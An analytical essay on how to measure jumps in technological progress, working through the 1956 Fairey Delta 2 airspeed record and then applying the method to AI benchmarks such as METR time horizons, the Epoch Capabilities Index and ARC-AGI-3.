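The size in years is the better guide to a jump's practical consequences. If aluminum became 20 percent cheaper in one year, buyers would get a price they had not expected for another ten years, whether or not the price often moves that much.

The distance in standard deviations is the better guide to whether something new has happened. A lead within the usual scatter needs no special explanation and gives a forecaster little reason to abandon the old trend. A lead of many standard deviations is a reason to look for a new method or material, even if it amounts to only a few years of progress, as with the chess rating that stood out to Grace.

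The size in years exaggerates trivial gains when the trend is nearly flat, and z, which divides by σ, exaggerates them when the series is very regular. If a trend is both flat and regular, the size of the jump in its original units or as a ratio is more informative than either measure.

Reporting both also makes it easier to check AI Impacts' judgment of whether a jump is robust, because a prediction interval widens when the earlier records are few or scattered. That judgment must still account for what the interval leaves out, such as missing records and doubts about the shape of the trend.

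A useful report gives the size of the jump in years, its distance from the trend in standard errors of the prediction, the number of earlier records and the start date. For the slow series, the report would include "39 years ahead, 1.3 standard deviations", so a reader would know not to make much of the 39. With only three earlier records, as for the Pyramid of Djoser, the regression has one degree of freedom, and a 95 percent interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the prediction. The estimate of the noise is then nearly worthless, and it is more honest to give the years and note that there are too few records to measure the scatter.

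## A full worked case: the 1956 airspeed record

On 10 March 1956 the test pilot Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet with triangular wings, at an average of 1,132 mph between Chichester and Ford in southern England. The previous official record was 822 mph. AI Impacts examined the official airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 and found that this was the only jump of more than ten years, at 19 years. The sixty earlier records are enough to repeat the calculation under other choices and see how much the 19-year figure changes.

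### The metric and the records

AI Impacts took its records from a Wikipedia list, which it did not verify. It understood the list to cover the fastest crewed aircraft of any class that could take off under their own power. It kept only official records, which the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) ratifies under rules it sets.

| Date | Aircraft | Record, mph |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903 | Wright Flyer | 6.82 |
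| 26 April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 469.2 |
| 7 November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 606.4 |
| 15 September 1948 | North American F-86 Sabre | 670.8 |
| 18 November 1952 | North American F-86D Sabre | 698.5 |
| 29 October 1953 | North American F-100 Super Sabre | 755.1 |
| 20 August 1955 | North American F-100C Super Sabre | 822.1 |
| 10 March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,132 |
| 1 May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 2,070.1 |
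| 28 July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 2,193.2 |

The records on either side of the jump are reliable. FAI's *H.A. Hanes (USA)* gives 1,323.312 km/h (822.3 mph) for the 1955 flight, and FAI's *Peter Twiss (GBR)* gives 1,822 km/h (1,132.1 mph) for the 1956 flight. For the official records from 1945 to 1955, the figures in Guinness World Records' *1956* differ from Wikipedia's by less than 0.2 mph.

The first entry is weaker because official records began only in 1906 and 6.82 mph was the Wright Flyer's ground speed into a gusty wind. The Wrights estimated its airspeed at 31 mph.

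Without the rule that an aircraft must take off under its own power, the Fairey Delta 2 would not have set a record. The rule excluded the Douglas Skyrocket research aircraft, which Scott Crossfield flew at more than 1,290 mph in November 1953, over two years before Twiss's flight (NASA, *50th Anniversary of First Mach 2 Flight Recalled*, 2003). The FAI had already declined to accept the Bell X-1's supersonic flight of 1947, because the X-1 was a rocket plane that a bomber carried up and dropped.

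The flying conditions also changed just before the jump. Pilots had to make the 3-kilometer record run below 100 meters, according to a July 1953 newspaper report reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *16 July 1953*. This Day in Aviation's *20 August 1955* says this was becoming too dangerous as speeds rose, and that the 1955 record was the first set at high altitude. It was also the first supersonic record. The 1955 and 1956 flights are comparable because both took place near 40,000 feet over the same type of course. But the prior rate comes almost entirely from flights near the ground, where the speed of sound is about 760 mph and drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches that speed. The old rule may therefore have held the record back in the early 1950s.

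### Reproducing the 19 years

AI Impacts treats the series as linear from 1903. The record rose 815.3 mph in the 51.7 years to August 1955, so the prior rate was 15.8 mph a year. The Fairey Delta 2 added 309.9 mph to the record, or 19.6 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the 203 days (0.56 years) between the two records leaves a jump of 19.1 years.

The doubtful first entry hardly affects the size of the jump, which is 19.7 years if the Flyer's speed was 31 mph and 18.4 years if the series starts with the first official record, 25.65 mph in 1906. Twiss's two runs, at 1,117 and 1,147 mph, differed by about two years of progress, so ordinary measurement error can't remove the jump either.

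The dates of the record attempts matter more. According to Flight International (1956), a Fairey spokesman told reporters in March 1956 that the aircraft had been exceeding 1,000 mph in routine development for some months. Fairey had kept the tests secret, fearing that American rivals would reach 1,000 mph first. If Twiss had made an official run at exactly 1,000 mph three months earlier, the series would contain jumps of 11 and 7 years instead of a single 19-year jump.

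### The other calculations

The table gives the size of the jump on five trends, first by AI Impacts' method and then from a least-squares fit to all the records since the start date. The last column gives the 1956 record's distance from the same fit in residual standard deviations. The exponential fits use the logarithm of speed.

| Trend and start date | Prior rate, first to last record | Size from the last record, years | Size from the fit, years | Residual standard deviations |
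|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, December 1903 (published) | 15.8 mph a year | 19.1 | 23.8 | 15.9 |
| Linear, November 1945 | 22.0 mph a year | 13.5 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| Linear, November 1952 | 44.9 mph a year | 6.3 | 6.2 | 25.4 |
| Exponential, December 1903 | 9.3 percent a year | 2.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Exponential, November 1945 | 3.1 percent a year | 9.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |

By AI Impacts' method, three of the five trends put the jump below ten years.

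The exponential trend from 1903 shrinks the jump most, but it fits the records poorly. The exponential through the first and last records gives 89 mph for September 1931, when the record was 407.5 mph. The least-squares exponential fits the middle better but gives 1,144 mph for August 1955, when the record was 822 mph. It makes the Fairey Delta 2 look ordinary only because it puts every jet of the early 1950s far below the trend. Exponential progress is common in technology, and AI Impacts leans toward exponentials when a trend's shape is ambiguous, but the shape here is not ambiguous. The size of the jump also depends on the dubious first entry, since replacing 6.82 mph with 31 mph raises it from 2.9 to 4.5 years under the two-record fit.

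The case for a linear trend from 1952 is stronger. The record rose only 28 mph in the four years to November 1952, then 124 mph in less than three, so someone in 1955 could reasonably have thought that progress had sped up. But that trend rests on seven records, five of them from a few months of 1953. AI Impacts also usually requires two discontinuities in a row before it starts a new, faster trend, and there had been none. The choice matters because a linear trend starting at any record from 1903 to 1948 makes the jump 12 to 20 years, while one starting at any record from November 1952 onward makes it 5 to 8.

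A start in November 1945 is easier to defend. Nobody had set an official record for six and a half years, and Guinness World Records lists a turbojet engine for every official record from 1945 to 1955, whereas the prewar holders had piston engines. But the least-squares line through all the records since 1903 gives 605 mph for that month, and the record was 606. The old trend had continued through the war and the change of engine, which is a good reason to keep the 1903 start.

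Starting in 1945 also makes it hard to tell whether the trend was linear or exponential. The straight line and the exponential through the first and last postwar records never differ by more than about 8 mph, which is less than half the typical scatter of the records around either. But the line gives a jump of 13.5 years and the exponential gives 9.7, on opposite sides of the threshold. Neither curve is wrong, so a researcher could reasonably have chosen the postwar start and the exponential, and would then have reported no discontinuity in the history of official airspeed records.

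Using a least-squares line instead of the first and last records makes little difference to the published case if the jump is still measured from the last record. Its size is then 19.5 years. Measuring from the line raises it to 23.8 years, because the 1955 record was already 66 mph above the line. That starting point suits a researcher who thinks part of the 1955 lead was luck.

### The noise in the trend

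The sixty earlier records lie close to their least-squares line, with a residual standard deviation of 23 mph, or 1.5 years of progress. The line gives 765 mph for March 1956, so the Fairey Delta 2's record was 367 mph above it. That is 15.9 residual standard deviations, or 15.3 standard errors of the prediction.

These figures somewhat overstate how unusual the 1956 record was, because the residuals are not independent. All seven records of 1920 lie 26 to 36 mph below the line. A fairer method lets shocks accumulate by using the gain in the standing record each calendar year. From 1904 to 1955 that gain averaged 15.7 mph, with a standard deviation of 25 mph. The 1956 gain of 310 mph is still 11.6 standard errors above what would be expected from those years. The largest earlier gain in a single year was 137 mph, in 1945, after six years without a record.

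The jump was far outside the scatter under four of the five trends, although its size ranges from 6 to 24 years depending on the trend. The exception is the exponential from 1903, which fits so loosely that a typical record misses it by a factor of about 1.5. This supports Grace's judgment that the jump was robust, which is a more stable finding than the 19-year estimate of its size.

### A faster trend

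AI Impacts reports that the record grew by 16 mph a year up to August 1955, when it reached 822 mph, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The second figure includes the jump itself, because the Fairey Delta 2 set the next record after August 1955. Starting from Twiss's record in that plane instead gives 103 mph a year, still more than six times the old rate.

The Fairey Delta 2 held the record for only 21 months. The McDonnell F-101A Voodoo reached 1,207.6 mph in December 1957, and there were seven more official records by May 1965. Without Twiss's flight, the Voodoo would have been 22 years ahead of the old trend. The discontinuity therefore reflects a generation of jets more than one British airplane, which is consistent with Fairey's fear of being beaten to 1,000 mph.

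The size of Twiss's jump in years doesn't capture most of the progress that followed. At the old rate, the record would have reached about 975 mph by May 1965. It actually reached 2,070 mph, 69 years ahead of the old trend. Twiss's jump contributed only a quarter of the gain since August 1955. The rest came in smaller steps, which a count of discontinuities leaves out.

The number of discontinuities also depends on recognizing the change of rate. AI Impacts started a new trend once in this series and lists no jump after 1956. If it had kept the trend from 1903, the Lockheed YF-12A of 1965 would have been a second discontinuity, of 11 years.

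The fast period also ended. The record rose only 11 mph a year from 1965 to 1976, when the SR-71 set the official record that still stands. If progress had continued at the old rate from 1955, the record would reach the SR-71's speed in about 2042. Anyone reporting the jump should therefore also give the rates before and after it, and the dates each covers.

### What to report with a size in years

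Someone who reads only "a 19-year discontinuity" can't tell which of these choices produced it. A report should include the following:

- The metric and its entry conditions. Here it is the official speed record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, with nearly all the earlier records set close to the ground.
- The data source, and whether anyone has checked it. AI Impacts used Wikipedia's list, and the FAI's own entries confirm the two records that determine the jump.
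- The shape of the prior trend, which is linear.
- The start date and the number of earlier records. These are December 1903 and sixty.
- The prior rate, 15.8 mph a year, in the metric's own units so that readers can judge whether it is plausible.
- The time since the last record, 0.56 years, and whether the size already excludes it.
- The range under other defensible choices. For the Fairey Delta 2 this is about 10 to 24 years, leaving out the 1952 start and the exponential from 1903 for the reasons above.
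- The noise. The residual standard deviation is 23 mph, or 1.5 years of progress, and the new record is 15 standard errors above the prediction.

Of these items, the range is the most likely to change a reader's mind. Nineteen years looks comfortably above a ten-year threshold until the reader sees that the range starts at 10. Reporting the noise then keeps readers from making the opposite mistake of dismissing the jump as a product of the method.

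### Signs of an unreliable figure

A nearly flat prior trend is the easiest problem to detect, because the researcher can calculate how many years of progress a small error in the record equals. One mile per hour equals about three weeks on the airspeed trend, so no plausible error matters. But one meter equals more than 700 years on a linear trend through the tallest structures before the Pyramid of Djoser, and an estimate of a prehistoric tower's height could easily be off by a meter.

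Two or three earlier records are too few, because one of them can determine the whole rate. With more, a researcher can drop the first and recalculate, whereas with only two this would leave no rate to calculate. Dropping the Wright brothers' first flight moves the start to their 37.85 mph flight of October 1904 and changes the published size of the 1956 jump only from 19.1 to 19.5 years.

Readers should also be suspicious of a start date just before or just after another jump. In May 1958 the Lockheed Starfighter raised the airspeed record by 196 mph. That jump was 0.8 years ahead if the prior trend starts in August 1955, because the rate then includes Twiss's jump. It was 4.1 years ahead if the trend starts with Twiss's record seven months later, and 8.4 years ahead if it starts in 1903. None of these reaches ten years, but they vary tenfold, and moving the start date by a single record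 changes the result about fivefold.

The last sign is a report that gives the size of a jump for only one trend shape. AI Impacts' airspeed page gives only the size against a linear trend. A straight line is the better choice for these records, but a reader can't know that without seeing the 2.9 years the exponential trend gives and the reasons for rejecting it.

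## Applying the measure to AI systems

The AI Impacts collection includes two AI cases, chess program ratings and image-recognition error rates. Neither contains a jump of ten years or more. Both series ended before the current period, in which some measures of AI double every few months, a pace that makes a ten-year jump practically impossible.

### Chess and image recognition

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale. On this scale, a given gap in ratings always means the same odds. A program rated 100 points above its opponent can expect to score about 64 percent at any level of play. A steady yearly gain in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the ratings as linear. It uses the best rating at the end of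 each year from 1984 to 2018.

One jump stands out in this series. On its AGI page, AI Impacts dates it to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years of progress, while in the chess study it is a four-year discontinuity in 2008. The sizes may differ because the four-year figure subtracts the year between two year-end ratings, but that would not explain the different dates.

Part of the jump came from faster hardware, because the association moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a huge jump then. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the difference between the Swedish jump and the jumps on the other lists. Those 120 points count toward how well a computer could play, but not toward progress in chess software.

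In 2012, the neural network AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet image-labeling contest and had an error rate of 16.4 percent. The best error rates had been 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump as 3 years of progress at the prior rate using the error rate, 4 years using its logarithm and 6 years using its inverse. AI Impacts finds the last two scales more plausible, because cutting the error rate from 50 percent to 49 should be easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1.

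The contest was only two years old, so the prior rate depends on a single interval, in which the best error rate fell by 2.4 points. If the 2011 winner had mislabeled 27 percent of the images, 1.2 points more than it did, AlexNet's jump would have been about 8, 10 and 14 years on the three scales, making it a moderate discontinuity on two of them. Two earlier records are also too few to estimate the noise. AI Impacts' finding is correct for the data it had, but it is weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth.

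### A record measured in days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group gives a model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's probability of success from the time a human needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and the model usually finishes much faster than a human would.

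In January, METR (2026) published revised horizons of 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 113 days later. The horizon rose by a factor of 1.77, or 0.82 of a doubling. Multiplying 0.82 by the prior doubling time in days gives the days of progress, and subtracting the 113 days that elapsed gives the size of the jump.

| Prior trend | Doubling time, days | Progress in the jump, days | Size of the jump, days |
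|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit since 2019 | 196.5 | 162 | 49 |
| METR's fit since 2023 | 130.8 | 108 | −5 |
| METR's fit since 2024 | 88.6 | 73 | −40 |
| First and last records, GPT-4 to o3 | 149 | 123 | 10 |

METR's three fits include GPT-5 and a later model, so they partly describe progress that nobody had seen in August 2025. The last row avoids this by using AI Impacts' two-record method, with a trend that runs from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to o3. GPT-5 was ten days early on that trend.

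Some of the gain attributed to GPT-5 may have come from earlier models. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released between o3 and GPT-5, and on METR's earlier set of tasks both scored above o3 and below GPT-5. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks and left these two out, so the new series may be missing two small records.

The uncertainty is much larger than any of the sizes in the table. METR's 95 percent interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, or about two doublings. That equals 180 days of progress on the fastest trend and 400 on the slowest. The interval overstates the uncertainty in comparing GPT-5 with o3, because much of it comes from METR's choice of tasks, and both models faced the same ones. But a lead of ten or even 49 days is still too small to detect with METR's measurements.

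The same problem affected a more dramatic result. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, discusses Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. This was above METR's trend line and twice the record of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. One doubling in two months is one month ahead of the fastest trend and about four and a half months ahead of the slowest. But METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress even on the fastest trend. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

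The result still surprised people who had relied on the old trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a record somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. That trend would have put a 12-hour horizon in August 2026 at the earliest, so Opus 4.6 was about six months early. This lead is larger than the one measured from GPT-5.2 because the previous records were already ahead of the old trend.

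Opus 4.6 showed less of a jump in its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, pointed out that this horizon lay roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. METR calculates the 50 and 80 percent horizons from the same curve, so if only one of them jumps, noise in the hardest tasks is a likely reason.

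#### Equal doublings may not be equal steps

Using a doubling time assumes that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a related assumption behind METR's curves, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. He reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

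The trend from GPT-4 to o3 includes that flat stretch. If Fithian is right, part of its fast doubling was easy progress, and the prior rate is too high a standard for judging models with horizons of several hours. GPT-5's ten-day lead might then understate its gain in ability. One remedy would be to measure the jump in Fithian's units of difficulty instead of doublings of human time.

### Years or months

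At a doubling time of 89 days, a ten-year jump requires about 41 doublings, a factor of more than two trillion. GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, so the next model would need a horizon of around a billion years of human work. The table gives the improvement a model would need for smaller leads, assuming it came out immediately after the last record.

| Lead over the prior trend | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 88.6 days |
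|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 1.9 times | 4.2 times |
| One year | 3.6 times | 17 times |
| Ten years | about 390,000 times | over 2 trillion times |

A finding that time horizons contain no ten-year discontinuity therefore says nothing about whether any model was a surprise.

A large jump in spending can also amount to only a few years of progress if the prior rate was fast. A commenter on Sempere's survey of 50 technologies considered a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. After five years the project might have cost $1 trillion, a 10,000-fold rise, or 13.3 doublings. At the rate AI training runs were then growing, that was a jump of slightly under four years. The commenter concluded that even this would not count as a discontinuity of any size under AI Impacts'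 method. The commenter also wanted to separate sudden spending from sudden technical progress, and another participant replied that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps had come from sudden spending too.

GPT-3, the language model that prompted the exchange, is an example of a notable AI jump on this scale. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Microsoft's largest model had 17 billion about four months earlier, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion a year before that. At the rate of growth between those two earlier models, GPT-3's tenfold increase would have taken eleven or twelve months, so it came seven or eight months early. That lead in parameter count was enough to make people argue about whether the trend had broken.

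Reporting jumps in months instead of years doesn't change the measure, but the threshold for a jump needs to change. It makes more sense to set the threshold by the noise in the trend, and to use months where the noise is a matter of months. A fixed threshold in months would fail in slow fields such as airspeed, where the noise alone was worth a year and a half. On METR's data, even a six-month lead would be hard to distinguish from noise, though it could still matter a great deal to someone deciding what safeguards next year's models need.

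At least one recent AI result came years earlier than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). The same team's earlier forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that models' no-CoT horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which covers only mathematics, is 30 minutes.

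If the 30-minute estimate is right, Astra arrived more than three years before the forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set, and the reported range is 8 minutes to an hour. Even at 8 minutes, Astra would be more than a year early. Any error in the forecast also affects the measured lead.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch has estimated that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The index rises roughly linearly, so the linear formula applies directly.

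In September 2026, Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out two days earlier. Two points take a little over a month and a half at the prior rate, so after subtracting the two days between releases, Astra was about a month and a half early. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, so there was no jump in software engineering.

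Claude Fable 5.2 set the next record on 9 November 2026, scoring 174 against Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A five-point gain takes 4.0 to 4.3 months at the prior rate. This one came after 67 days, so Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead of that rate. A ten-year jump would be at least 140 points, 28 times this gain.

Astra's score is 166 in one account and 169 in the other. A researcher who took the old score for Astra and the new one for Fable 5.2 would calculate a lead of four to five months instead of two. Epoch had just changed its statistical method, but Bogaart and colleagues say this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Whatever caused the rest of the difference, the two models' scores have to come from the same edition of the index.

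*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives better-justified ranges for the scores, along with the probability that one model is better than another. Epoch puts the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99 percent, but only at 72 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. An apparent jump between two models with such similar scores could easily not be real, so the probability is more useful to report than a lead of a few weeks.

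Epoch describes Fable 5.2 as above the trend for reasoning models. That trend leaves out Astra, whereas the two-month figure above is measured from Astra's record. If Astra was itself above the trend, Fable 5.2's lead in Epoch's comparison includes Astra's lead. Bogaart and colleagues add that Fable's score is only one data point.

### Difficulties peculiar to benchmarks

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model completes, which limits the size of a jump and makes it depend heavily on the scale. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of interactive environments, and humans can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best AI score was 0.50 percent around its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September.

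Astra has a second score from the same day, 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, gives 62.7 percent. The second score comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

The table gives Astra's lead in months on three scales, with March and July as the prior trend. The logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit, is the logarithm of the ratio of the percentage solved to the percentage failed.

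| Scale on which progress is linear | Standard harness, 62.7 percent | Provider Adapter harness, 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage solved | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Logarithm of the odds | −0.1 | 5.6 |

ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure. On that score, Astra was three months early or slightly late, depending on the scale. The second column mixes a gain in the model with a change in the equipment, as the Swedish chess list did when it changed computers. The eight months at the top of that column are almost the maximum, because a perfect score would have added only a tenth of a point. At this prior rate, a percentage scale could never show a jump of a year.

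Using the odds removes the cap but gives the last few tasks a lot of weight. On that scale, the step from 99 to 99.9 percent is larger than the step from 30 to 63 percent. A few faulty tasks, or tasks whose answers leaked into a model's training data, could then determine the size of the jump.

#### Changing the test

METR's January 2026 revision shows how much changing the set of tasks can affect the measure. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and more than doubled the number that take a human eight hours or longer. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. GPT-5 was five days behind the trend since 2019 on the old tasks and 49 days ahead on the new ones, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

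METR also moved its tests to different software at that time. With the tasks unchanged, the move lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78, equivalent to 24 to 53 days of progress depending on the trend. On the new tasks, the two software systems gave almost the same result for o3, 116 and 119 minutes, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to the software. In March 2026 it corrected a separate statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Routine changes to the tests or analysis can therefore create or erase a lead of a few weeks.

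A researcher can join two versions of a test if some models have taken both. METR did something similar for its trend since 2019, using old estimates for the three earliest models, which it could not easily run again. Joining adds error, so it is safest to place the join well away from the jump and measure the last two records on the same version.

#### Short lives

A benchmark is most useful while models pass some of its tasks and fail others. In May 2026, when METR's revised task set was a few months old, the group warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model slightly ahead of the trend and one far ahead of it would both have been measured only as "above 16 hours". ARC-AGI-3 was new in March, and by September one harness had scored so high on it that the benchmark could not measure further progress.

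This leaves little time to establish a prior trend. When AI Impacts measured Peter Twiss's airspeed record, it had sixty earlier records over half a century. A benchmark may provide only three or four before it becomes too easy for new models, and progress is often fastest at the start, which makes the prior rate as fragile as it was for AlexNet. Indexes that combine many benchmarks, such as Epoch's, last longer because new tests can replace old ones, but each replacement may change the scale.

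On 20 November 2026, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

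The tasks that software can score automatically have the fastest trends and the best records. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. He argues that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. OpenAI's metric differs from METR's, and four months is a short time, but the comparison is a good reason not to read a two-month lead on an index as a two-month lead in useful work.

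### A jump or a faster rate

A faster rate of progress, not only a jump, can put AI years ahead of its old trend. In an example from *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons double every three and a half months instead of every seven months. After two years, they are about ten times as long as they would have been. At the old rate, that gain would have taken another two years.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use a lasting doubling of the rate of progress as a threshold for judging how much AI is speeding up AI research. A single model that arrived two months earlier than the prior rate implied would not meet it, but a year in which every model arrived slightly early could.

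METR examined this question at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with access to internal data. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and included unreleased Anthropic models. It estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It described this as roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

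If we subtract the year that passed, as we do for a jump, Anthropic's models are about 0.9 years ahead of their old trend, with a range of 0.5 to 1.8. That lead is far larger than any single step on the public index, but far below ten years. According to thezvi, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. When the unreleased models are included, the change looks like a faster rate.

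METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI probably accounts for most of it, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025.

If AI accounted for between half and all of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.45 to 1.9. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, did not cross its threshold for this risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that METR's estimate rules out confidence in that decision. METR's estimate includes a somewhat stronger internal model, so the two judgments do not cover exactly the same system, but a central estimate of 1.9 is close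 enough to 2 that thezvi's objection is reasonable.

Fable 5.2's November record on Epoch's index was a gain of 5 points in 67 days. That is a rate of 27 points a year, or 1.8 to 1.9 times the trend. It could be a jump of two months' progress on an unchanged trend, or an ordinary step on a trend that is nearly twice as fast. Later records can distinguish these possibilities. If the rate is still 14 to 15 points a year, the best score in May 2027 should be about 181. If the rate has doubled, the score should be about 188. The seven-point difference is more than twice the revision already made to Astra's score.
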